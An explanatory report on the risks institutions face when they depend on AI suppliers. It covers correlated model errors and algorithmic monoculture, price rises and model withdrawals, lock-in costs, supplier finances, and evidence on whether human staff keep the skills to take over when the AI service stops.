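Drift checks monitor live work, where nobody yet knows the right answers, for changes in the pattern of the tool's answers. Suppose the tool in the hypothetical hospital's emergency department normally rates 12 per cent of the 240 daily patients as urgent, and the share falls to 8 per cent. A drop from 29 urgent patients to 19 on one day could be chance, but a drop from about 202 to 134 over a week almost certainly isn't. The drop doesn't show whether the tool or the patients have changed, but the hospital can find out by running the fixed cases again, since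 those patients stay the same.

Another useful signal is how often staff correct the tool, such as when a nurse overrides the urgency it suggests. This signal becomes less useful if nurses get into the habit of accepting whatever the tool suggests, because the resulting fall in overrides looks like an improvement.

The institution can work out how often to run these checks by setting an impact tolerance for correctness. Most tolerances are measured in hours, which suits outages. The benefits office could instead set a limit of 100 wrongful rejections before it notices a problem. With the payslip fault causing 120 a week, it would reach that limit in under six days, so a weekly test would be too slow. It should set a second limit on the time it takes to find and correct the bad decisions. To meet that limit, it needs a record of which model version, prompt and settings produced each decision.

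### Why better decisions for each can be worse for all

A model can cause trouble when many institutions share it, even if its performance has not declined. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as many farmers may plant one variety of wheat. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms can make worse decisions as a group after each adopts the same, more accurate algorithm.

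An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, one of whom is far better than the others. The firms take turns choosing, in random order. Each firm's recruiters rank the best applicant first 60 per cent of the time. If the other firm has already hired one of the weaker two, the recruiters choose the best applicant over the remaining one 70 per cent of the time. A commercial algorithm ranks the best applicant first 80 per cent of the time and last the other 20 per cent.

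The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her, averaged over choosing first and choosing second.

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 44% | 37% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both adopt it, each firm's chance of hiring the candidate drops from 44 to 40 per cent, and the chance that either hires her drops from 88 to 80 per cent. This is because a second firm with its own recruiter often catches the first firm's mistake, while one that shares the algorithm has the same ranking and passes her over as well.

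The loss depends on the numbers. If the algorithm ranked her first 90 per cent of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is important because firms can lose without any bug, outage or unusual event, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaced.

Shared errors matter to anyone who relies on a second chance. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives the example of someone who applies to several banks. If the banks' models make the same mistakes, applying to several is closer to applying to just one.

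Banks can make the same mistake even if each uses its own model. Suppose one qualified borrower in 1,000 has an unusual work history, and every bank trains its model on the same 3,000 past cases. There is a 5 per cent chance that none of those cases includes such a borrower. If so, all the models may reject these borrowers, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from people who would default, and each model will still look accurate overall. Cohen and colleagues point out that retraining on the same data with different random choices does little to correct this kind of error. Doubling the data would cut the chance of missing these borrowers to about 0.25 per cent.

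### Different models, same mistakes

Correlated error is the tendency of different models, or copies of one model, to be wrong on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a model from a different company provides an independent second opinion. The study covers more than 350 models, using answers from two public leaderboards and the researchers' own hiring test.

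One leaderboard covered 71 models and used questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked at random from the wrong answers. The other leaderboard covered 349 models, and its questions usually had ten possible answers. Its average was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

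Two models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An institution that buys the two best models may get a less independent second opinion than it expects. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them, so a supplier map would have shown two independent models.

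For the hiring test, 20 models scored 60 CVs against job descriptions. Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. With the models, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't measure wrongful rejections.

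The results were more favourable in a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. Firms did best when they used the latest model from each AI company. These models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models, but in this market their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

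Kim and colleagues also tried using one model to grade another, which institutions often do because it is cheap. The grader tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A hospital that has a second model check the first one's notes every night should expect the results to look too good, and should also have doctors check a sample of the notes.

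Asking the same model several times helps even less. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small open-weight model bet against one another on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between their errors was about 0.70, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters, where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation:

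N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies of the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies were worth about the same. Using models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten models worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. The questions came from a test about common misconceptions, which may have made the models' mistakes more alike than they would be on ordinary work.

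### Forecasts, and whether the errors reach people

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some outcomes had probably appeared in the models' training data, but excluding the 27 per cent of questions where this seemed likely hardly changed the average correlation.

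Those correlations are a poor measure of how alike the models' reasoning is. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. When something surprising happens, every forecaster has a large error, even those with nothing in common. Suppose two people know nothing about a set of events, half of which happen. If their guesses scatter independently around 50 per cent, typically by 20 percentage points, their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86. Spiro's figures do show that the three models tended to miss together, which makes averaging their forecasts less useful.

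Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers over that time, but mainly because both were closer to the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models.

This is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro thought a proper test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models. A clerk who has 300 claims to read and a model that is usually right has much more reason to copy it.

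### Hard questions or similar models

Models could agree often because some questions are hard for everyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' paper, and Raghavan worked on the original 2021 argument.

Showing that models agree too much requires a baseline for how much they should agree. If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of questions. But if both do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, they will agree more often than that, even with no link between them. Jo and colleagues allowed for this with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. The excess agreement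 then shrank substantially, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

Jo and colleagues explain a weakness in their own method. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is, so the analyst estimates difficulty from how many models get the question wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the method will attribute the shared errors to difficulty.

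They showed this with models that predict people's incomes. When they analysed 40 models of a single type, the errors seemed unrelated, even though the models were built in much the same way. The correlation appeared only after they added models of other types, which got some of the supposedly hard cases right. The same thing happened with OpenAI's models on the smaller leaderboard.

Jo and colleagues concluded that the smaller leaderboard can't settle the question, because its models may be too similar. On the larger one, they found two groups of models that seemed to reflect who made them and how, and took this as evidence of some real monoculture. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to decide, and justify, which causes of agreement they consider normal.

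### Why shared difficulty still matters

The dispute affects what an institution should do about correlated errors, but it matters less to the people those errors harm. A tenant who loses rent support because two models misread the same payslip is no better off if the payslip was hard to read.

Software engineers worked through this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically why the versions would fail together even if the teams never spoke. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so each input has its own failure rate, the chance that a newly written version gets it wrong. Let m be the average of those rates across all inputs, and v their variance, a measure of how much they differ. Then:

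chance that two versions both fail = m² + v

Suppose 20 per cent of cases are hard, and each version fails on 40 per cent of them. The other 80 per cent are easy, and each version fails on 2.5 per cent of those. Overall, each version fails on 10 per cent of cases. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on 1 per cent of cases. But both fail on 16 per cent of the hard cases and 0.0625 per cent of the easy ones, which comes to 3.25 per cent of all cases. The formula gives the same answer, since m² is 0.01 and v is 0.0225.

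The two versions in this example share only the work, yet they fail together more than three times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A good enough adjustment for difficulty would leave no excess agreement between them. Backup services also fail together more often when their outages have common causes, but with wrong answers the shared cause can be the case itself.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Individual versions seldom failed, but they failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict, with as many as eight failing on a single case. The experiment covered only one fairly small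 program, but it showed that writing versions separately does not guarantee that their failures will be unrelated.

If shared difficulty is the main cause, buying a model from another company won't help much. A checker who finds different cases difficult would help more. In the example, a clerk who also made mistakes on 10 per cent of cases, but was equally likely to err on hard and easy ones, would miss the model's errors on only 1 per cent of all cases. Sending all the hard cases to experienced clerks would help too, since the two models are both wrong on only about 0.06 per cent of the easy cases.

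The office first has to know which cases are hard. Comparing two models' answers is an easy way to flag some of them, but it misses the cases where both models are wrong, because they can only approve or reject a claim and so make the same wrong decision. At 4,000 claims a week, a shared error rate of 3.25 per cent means 130 wrong decisions. To find any of them, the office needs clerks to decide a random sample of claims each week without seeing the models' answers.

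## Price rises, usage limits and withdrawn models

Outages and wrong answers are faults that a supplier usually wants to fix. A supplier can also lawfully change or end a service for ordinary commercial reasons, as the benefits office's provider did when it retired an old model version. Suppliers usually give a date for such changes, which allows customers some time to prepare, but the changes tend to be permanent.

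Customers should compare the notice they get with the time they need to switch. An office that needs five months to switch and gets one month's notice has to get through the other four months by paying more, using less or going back to manual work.

### What suppliers have changed, and with how much notice

Suppliers often raise prices to recover the cost of new features, including ones some customers never asked for. In January 2025 Google built its Gemini AI into Workspace, its office software, and raised the standard business plan from $12 to $14 per user a month. Existing customers started paying more about two months later. An organisation that had been buying Gemini separately for $20 saved $18 per user a month, while one that didn't want it paid 17 per cent more for its email and documents.

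Flat fees become expensive for a supplier when some customers use far more than others. Cursor, an AI coding tool, used to include 500 requests a month in its $20 plan. In June 2025 its maker replaced them with $20 worth of model use at the model makers' own prices, which typically bought about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The company said that newer models take on longer tasks, so hard requests cost it many times as much as simple ones. Existing subscribers could keep the old limit. Less than three weeks later, the company apologised for handling the change badly and offered to refund unexpected charges.

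AI companies use limits to ration computing when there isn't enough for everyone. In July 2025 Anthropic gave a month's notice of new weekly limits on Claude subscriptions, which it expected to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers. It blamed people who shared accounts or ran its coding tool around the clock, including one whose usage on a $200 plan was worth tens of thousands of dollars. Earlier that month it had tightened limits without announcing the change.

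Providers retire old models because keeping each one running uses computing power and engineers' time. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. In January 2026 it gave about two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o again, and reported that only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that can still be hundreds of thousands of people. Software that called GPT-4o through the API kept working both times. API customers generally get more notice, and Anthropic's policy has been to give them at least 60 days.

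A change of terms can make a tool unusable even though it still works. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans to let it train models on their conversations, and gave them about a month to decide. For those who agreed, it extended storage from 30 days to five years. Business contracts were exempt, but a clinic whose doctors used personal accounts might have found that the doctors were breaking its rules on patient data.

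A supplier's sale can end a product faster than any of these. Humane, which made a $699 wearable AI assistant, sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million in February 2025 and gave owners ten days before the devices lost their connection to its servers. Even a rumoured sale can disrupt service. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf complained that Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's customers had no contract with Anthropic and no say in the decision. A hospital could be in the same position if its note-taking vendor were about to be sold to a competitor of the vendor's AI supplier.

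### The pause of November 2026

Delaying a model has much milder effects than withdrawing one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. The company had also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted that the delay did not affect the models customers were already using. Amodei cited security and alignment (making models behave as people intend) and said no incident had prompted the decision.

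So no institution lost a service. An institution could still suffer if it had planned around the next model, for example by putting off buying a backup until something better came out. The delay could also last longer than six weeks, because Anthropic may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Waiting for a rival's next model might not help, because OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

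Customers can also lose a model already in service, as they did with another Anthropic model, Fable, in June 2026. The US government told Anthropic to fix a way around the model's safeguards before Fable could return. On the seventh day of the interruption, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that he thought it slightly less likely than not that Fable would be back by 1 July. A customer needs the same plan for a week without Fable whether the cause is a government order or a commercial decision.

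### The one-dollar deals

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, arranged some of the cheapest AI contracts on record. In August 2025 it announced that each agency could have ChatGPT for $1 (GSA, 2025). Six days later it announced a $1 deal for Claude, open to all three branches of government (GSA, 2025). Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the OneGov programme by May 2026, making AI available to about 3.4 million people.

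All three offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. In August, FedScoop found no public plan for what would follow. The table draws on later reports, including *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (FedScoop), *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026), *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

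| Product | What followed | When the news came |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% off metered use until 31 December 2028 | 20 days before the old offer ended |
| Claude | One-month extension at $1 | 13 days before |
| Claude | 40% off metered use | 4 days before the extension ended |
| Gemini | Extension at 47 cents to 15 November | In September |
| Gemini | Second extension, to 28 February 2027 | 2 days after the first had ended |

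An agency that relied on public announcements would not have had time to run a competition, test a rival and move its staff, though agencies may have been told more in private.

The new terms were better than a customer in that position might have feared. According to GSA, the ChatGPT agreement has no platform fee or minimum order, and its discount lasts 27 months. OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user. Agencies had some bargaining power because they negotiated through one buyer and three companies wanted the business.

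Still, the $1 price did not show what the service would cost. If an agency's 10,000 employees each used $10 worth of AI a month at list prices, the agency would pay $1.2 million a year without a discount, $600,000 with OpenAI's discount or $720,000 with Anthropic's. When the GSA announced the ChatGPT deal, it put the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion for roughly 3.5 million employees. If it measured those savings against ordinary prices, they were worth about $400 per employee.

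Metered use also makes the bill harder to predict. Wilkinson cited a complaint by the research firm Gartner that vendors don't make clear how they count and charge for tokens, the fragments of text by which they measure use. Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and check consumption reports regularly. However, a limit protects the budget by stopping the service. If an agency budgets for 30 days of normal use and its staff use 25 per cent more than expected, a hard limit cuts everyone off after the 24th day. Agencies would do better to set separate limits, so that staff who draft speeches run out before staff who process claims.

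### How customers lose the ability to leave

Lock-in means that a customer's position weakens after it adopts a product. Before the benefits office bought its model, it could choose between several providers or keep its clerks, so no provider could charge much more than the clerks cost.

The office then adapted its work to one supplier. Engineers wrote prompts for that supplier's model and connected it to the claims system with the supplier's tools. Experienced clerks spent weeks checking the model's answers on old claims. None of this work would transfer fully to another model.

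When the office then moved its clerks to other jobs, it lost the alternative that had kept the price down. Bringing clerks back would take months of hiring and training, and during those months a provider can charge much more before the office would choose to go without the service.

Habit also makes switching harder. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, said in a webinar that most people stay with the tools they have because moving is such a pain, FedScoop reported. She said she "would weep" if she had to delete her Claude account and its projects. Staff who lose a favourite tool may also keep using it without permission. In a Thomson Reuters study, 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved.

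Tillipman argued that agencies had already lost their leverage because of the steep discounts, and noted that federal purchasing rules include a warning about suppliers who price below cost to win entry. The terms agreed that autumn suggest agencies had kept more leverage than she feared. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) wrote that the military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated its maker a supply-chain risk. If so, the military probably could not replace Claude quickly.

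A calculation shows how much lock-in could be worth to a supplier. Suppose the office pays $200,000 a year, a rival charges the same, and moving to the rival would cost a one-time $600,000. That might consist of $150,000 for new prompts and connections, $120,000 for testing, $180,000 for purchasing and security reviews, $100,000 for training and $50,000 for running both services for three months.

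Over three years, moving to the rival costs $600,000 plus three fees of $200,000, or $1.2 million. Staying costs the same if the current supplier charges $400,000 a year. The supplier could therefore double its fee before leaving saved any money. In general:

highest fee worth paying = rival's yearly fee + switching cost ÷ years

| Situation | Highest fee worth paying | Possible rise |
|---|---|---|
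| As above, over three years | $400,000 | 100% |
| The office looks only one year ahead | $800,000 | 300% |
| The office looks five years ahead | $320,000 | 60% |
| A tested backup cuts the switching cost to $150,000 | $250,000 | 25% |
| The rival's fee halves each year, over three years | $317,000 | 58% |

Public bodies with annual budgets struggle with price rises because a move that saves money over three years can look unaffordable in the first. A backup that staff have already tested helps with price rises as well as outages. If the backup reduces the possible increase from $200,000 to $50,000 a year, it may be worth buying even if the main service never fails.

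These figures are upper limits that a supplier will rarely reach, because it doesn't know exactly what leaving would cost each customer. If it charges everyone the same published price, a rise aimed at customers who are stuck will also drive away those who can leave easily. Individually negotiated contracts give customers less protection, since the supplier can charge more to a customer that seems unable to leave.

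Contracts can also make it harder for customers to switch providers. Kahn reported that Anthropic, worried about how easily its customers can leave, has been offering cheaper tokens to those who sign non-cancellable, multi-year deals with a minimum spend. The discount may be a good bargain, but a customer who wants a cheaper or better model during the term would still owe the minimum.

### Falling prices and rising bills

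The evidence against large, lasting price rises is strong. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year.

Rivals and open-weight models make it hard for any supplier to keep prices high. If a provider doubles the price of an ordinary model, many customers can buy similar quality elsewhere. A customer that uses an open-weight model can change hosts without changing the model. The developer can't withdraw copies that others already hold, though a host can stop offering the model. An office that needs the same model for ten years could keep a copy and pay someone to run it.

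Anthropic's accounts also suggest that its prices are well above the direct cost of serving customers. Kahn reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving tokens was $2.4 billion. Computing for research and development cost another $9.7 billion. Anthropic therefore has room to cut prices, and its share prospectus lists having to cut them as a risk. A customer that has modest needs and can easily change models should expect to pay less over time.

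However, the savings go mainly to customers who switch models. Getting the same score for less usually requires a newer model or a different provider, and the old model may stay at the same price until its provider withdraws it. The office has to test each replacement and adjust its prompts. If the model costs $200,000 a year, a large price cut easily pays for that work, but at $5,000 a year it may not.

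A total bill can also rise while prices fall, because it depends on three things:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Suppose the price per token falls 13-fold in a year, while the office switches from single questions to an AI agent that uses five times as many tokens per claim and gives it three times as many claims. The office's bill rises by about 15 per cent, because 5 × 3 ÷ 13 is 1.15. If the office always buys the newest model and the price per token stays the same, the bill rises 15-fold.

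Anthropic's first-half revenue grew 1,300 per cent, mostly from business customers who pay by usage. Some of that growth came from new customers, and the figures don't show how much the average customer's bill rose. A bigger bill isn't necessarily a failure, since an office may be getting more useful work for the money. It threatens the office's service when the extra AI work replaces staff and the office then can't afford to keep paying for it.

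### Suppliers that depend on outside money

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Its revenue has since grown quickly, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The company told investors that its operating loss for that quarter was over $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). A later article, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), gave a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic. The $10.9 billion figure probably leaves out some costs.

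How long OpenAI's money would last matters more to a customer. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company was on track to use $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI began 2026 with roughly $25 billion in cash, according to the balance sheet Quartz (2026) described, and raised $122 billion in March, according to Staunton. If investors have paid in the full $122 billion, about $62 billion would remain at the end of 2027.

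Other forecasts are worse. PitchBook (2026), which researches private investments, cites OpenAI's own projection of $63 billion for 2027, which would leave about $39 billion. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI will need nearly $110 billion in 2028, including the cost of building computing capacity. On these figures, OpenAI looks unlikely to run out of money next year, but it will need much more from investors or lenders by 2028.

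Anthropic is in a stronger position for now. Mowshowitz read its prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Its weakness is its commitments to buy cloud computing. Kahn reported that these total at least $475 billion, much of it payable whether or not customers use the service. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, just over 2 per cent of those commitments. A long fall in demand could therefore make a profitable service unaffordable.

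Investors have been somewhat nervous about AI, and AI shares fell in late 2026. According to Landymore, OpenAI put its annualised revenue, an estimate of what it will earn over a year, at about $50 billion in October. That was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, and the gap added to speculation about a bubble. But Anthropic's shares, which it listed in November, rose about 7 per cent when it announced its pause, as Nolan noted.

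If a big provider failed, its model would probably stay available at first. Serving customers brings in money, so a buyer or administrator would have good reason to keep the model running and cut research first. Customers would more likely see higher prices, fewer older models and slower repairs. The exit would become disorderly if the buyer or administrator could not keep the service running, perhaps because cloud companies stopped supplying computing over unpaid bills or the engineers who maintained it left. Customers who had paid in advance would usually have to wait with other creditors for repayment. Nobody else could lawfully run a closed model without permission from whoever then owned it.

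Smaller suppliers are a more immediate concern. Builder.ai, a London company that used AI to help customers build apps, had raised about $450 million before it entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025, after a lender seized $37 million from its accounts. An institution that buys AI through an application vendor should ask for the vendor's financial statements as well as the model provider's. It should also keep its own copies of its data, prompts and test cases, because a failed vendor may have no staff left to send them.

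### Writing a price or withdrawal scenario

A scenario of this kind needs a dated announcement, a notice period and the customer's estimate of how long it would take to switch. The cases above suggest testing it with no notice, ten days, a month and 60 days. The writer should also name the person who can approve extra spending, since a service can stop while a department waits for permission to pay for it.

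Suppose the benefits office pays its AI provider about $16,700 a month and needs five months to move to another. On 1 March the provider announces that it will double the price on 1 April and, on 1 June, withdraw the version the office uses. The office starts moving at once and expects to finish on 1 August.

The office can afford the extra $33,400 that the higher price adds to its costs in April and May. But the model's retirement leaves it without a tested model throughout June and July, when about 35,000 claims will arrive. Eleven clerks could assess only a few thousand of them.

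The office's only quicker option is the provider's own replacement model, which it could test in three months because the tools and contract stay the same. So it will probably abandon the move, accept the replacement and keep paying the doubled price, although a rival charges half as much. The retirement date stopped the office from refusing the higher price, even though the retirement had looked like a technical problem and the price rise like a budgeting one.

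The office should run the scenario again with different contract terms to see which are worth paying for. A price cap would save it money this year but leave it without a tested model in June if the replacement failed its tests. Six months' notice of any retirement would let the office finish moving to another model before the old one is withdrawn. If the provider won't agree to that, the office can shorten the move by keeping a second model tested, with up-to-date prompts and a signed contract.

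## Whether people can take over when the service stops

If a model is gone and no other is ready, the remaining people have to do the work. Institutions routinely name human oversight as their answer to AI failure. Shelby accepts that answer only if there are enough people to do the work, they still know how to do it without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. On this view, a fallback that an institution has documented but not resourced is not a control. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" if the manual process has been closed or has deteriorated.

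The benefits office has eleven clerks who know the work, but they are too few to do all of it. Another office might have 200 employees, none of whom has ever decided a claim unaided. Both offices could write "revert to manual processing" in their emergency plans, and a reader couldn't tell from the plans which problem each office had.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers automate a task because they think people do it less reliably than machines, but then rely on people to take over when the machine fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants and other automated systems. Skills fade without use, so an operator who used to run a process by hand may be inexperienced again after months of watching a control system.

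Taking over also demands more skill than the old job did, because the operator steps in when something has already gone wrong and must first work out what state the process is in, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

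Office work is more forgiving in one way, because a clerk can read a file twice before deciding, whereas a furnace keeps heating while its operator thinks. But claims keep arriving while the clerk reads, so the office faces a growing backlog instead of a sudden emergency.

### The first hours and days without AI

Wu compared the AI outage registry with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that shows both when an account releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade. In Wu's statistical model, the number of accounts releasing a new program fell to 67 per cent of normal on the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI. It was 82 per cent of normal one day after the outage, 66 per cent after two days, and 123 per cent after three. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal. The rebound may mean that people had merely postponed their work,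 but it could be chance.

Programs that were already running mostly kept trading at their usual rate. The AI had helped to write them but took no part in the trades, because the programs have to act within milliseconds and a request to a language model takes seconds. But forced sales of borrowers' collateral were less common during outages. Wu could not explain this, and the drop did not clearly begin and end with the outages.

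These results suggest that an outage delays improvements when AI helps build something that then runs by itself, but stops the service when every case needs a fresh answer from the model, as in the benefits office. The five other outage studies that Wu cites cover questions about financial markets, such as whether investors trade less when ChatGPT is down. Wu points out that market totals alone can't distinguish building trading software from using it.

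A longer interruption began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They reported that the Italian users' output fell by about 50 per cent for two business days and then recovered.

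That figure, which people still quote, covers only releases of finished software by users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. About 2.4 per cent of these users made a release on a given day, and the ban cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. Their broader activity did not change significantly, and neither did any of the study's measures for users who listed no organisation.

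*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced the earlier paper, used more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and covered four working days on each side of the ban. It found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that other people file, though the evidence for this was fairly weak.

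One explanation is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often gave faulty code, which inexperienced programmers took a long time to spot and repair. Losing a much better model today could have the opposite effect. The ban also left other AI tools available, including GitHub Copilot and Claude, and Italians searched more for software to get around the ban. The study is therefore closer to a test of losing one supplier than of working without AI.

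Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, came closer to removing AI altogether. Ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, agreed to avoid language models for four working days and kept diaries. They put some tasks off until the study ended, dropped others and accepted lower standards. One stopped polishing the English in emails to a professor. Several had forgotten how long their work took without help, and a private tutor changed her schedule or worked late to keep up.

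Some participants benefited, understanding their work better and feeling more pride in it. The study did not measure how much anyone got done, and its ten participants were volunteers who knew the end date, which made it an easier test than an unexpected outage. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a programming assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study probably missed other people for the same reason, and an institution most needs to know about their experience.

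### Whether the skill is still there

The most encouraging evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company, some of whom had a tool that suggested replies. The tool sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, agents who had used it for one month were not much faster than they had been before they had it, but agents who had used it for three months were.

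Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month showed this gain, which suggests that these agents had learned from the suggestions. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare and may have happened at unusual times. During outages, the researchers could measure only how long each chat lasted, so they don't know whether the quick answers solved the customers' problems.

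NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* says these outages suggest that the tool had not deskilled the workforce. That is reasonable for a tool of this kind, but the agents had never stopped doing the job. Even on an ordinary day, the tool offered nothing in 30 to 40 per cent of chats and agents adopted only about 38 per cent of its suggestions, so they were practising without it every hour.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using such a system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical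 reasoning, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study covered 1,443 procedures, and the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and thought overreliance on AI was part of the reason. But the researchers had not randomly assigned patients to the two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could also have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was to blame.

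A Norwegian trial then followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded the doctors' 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those that found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
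| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise to 39.5 per cent was statistically significant. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and the trial found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

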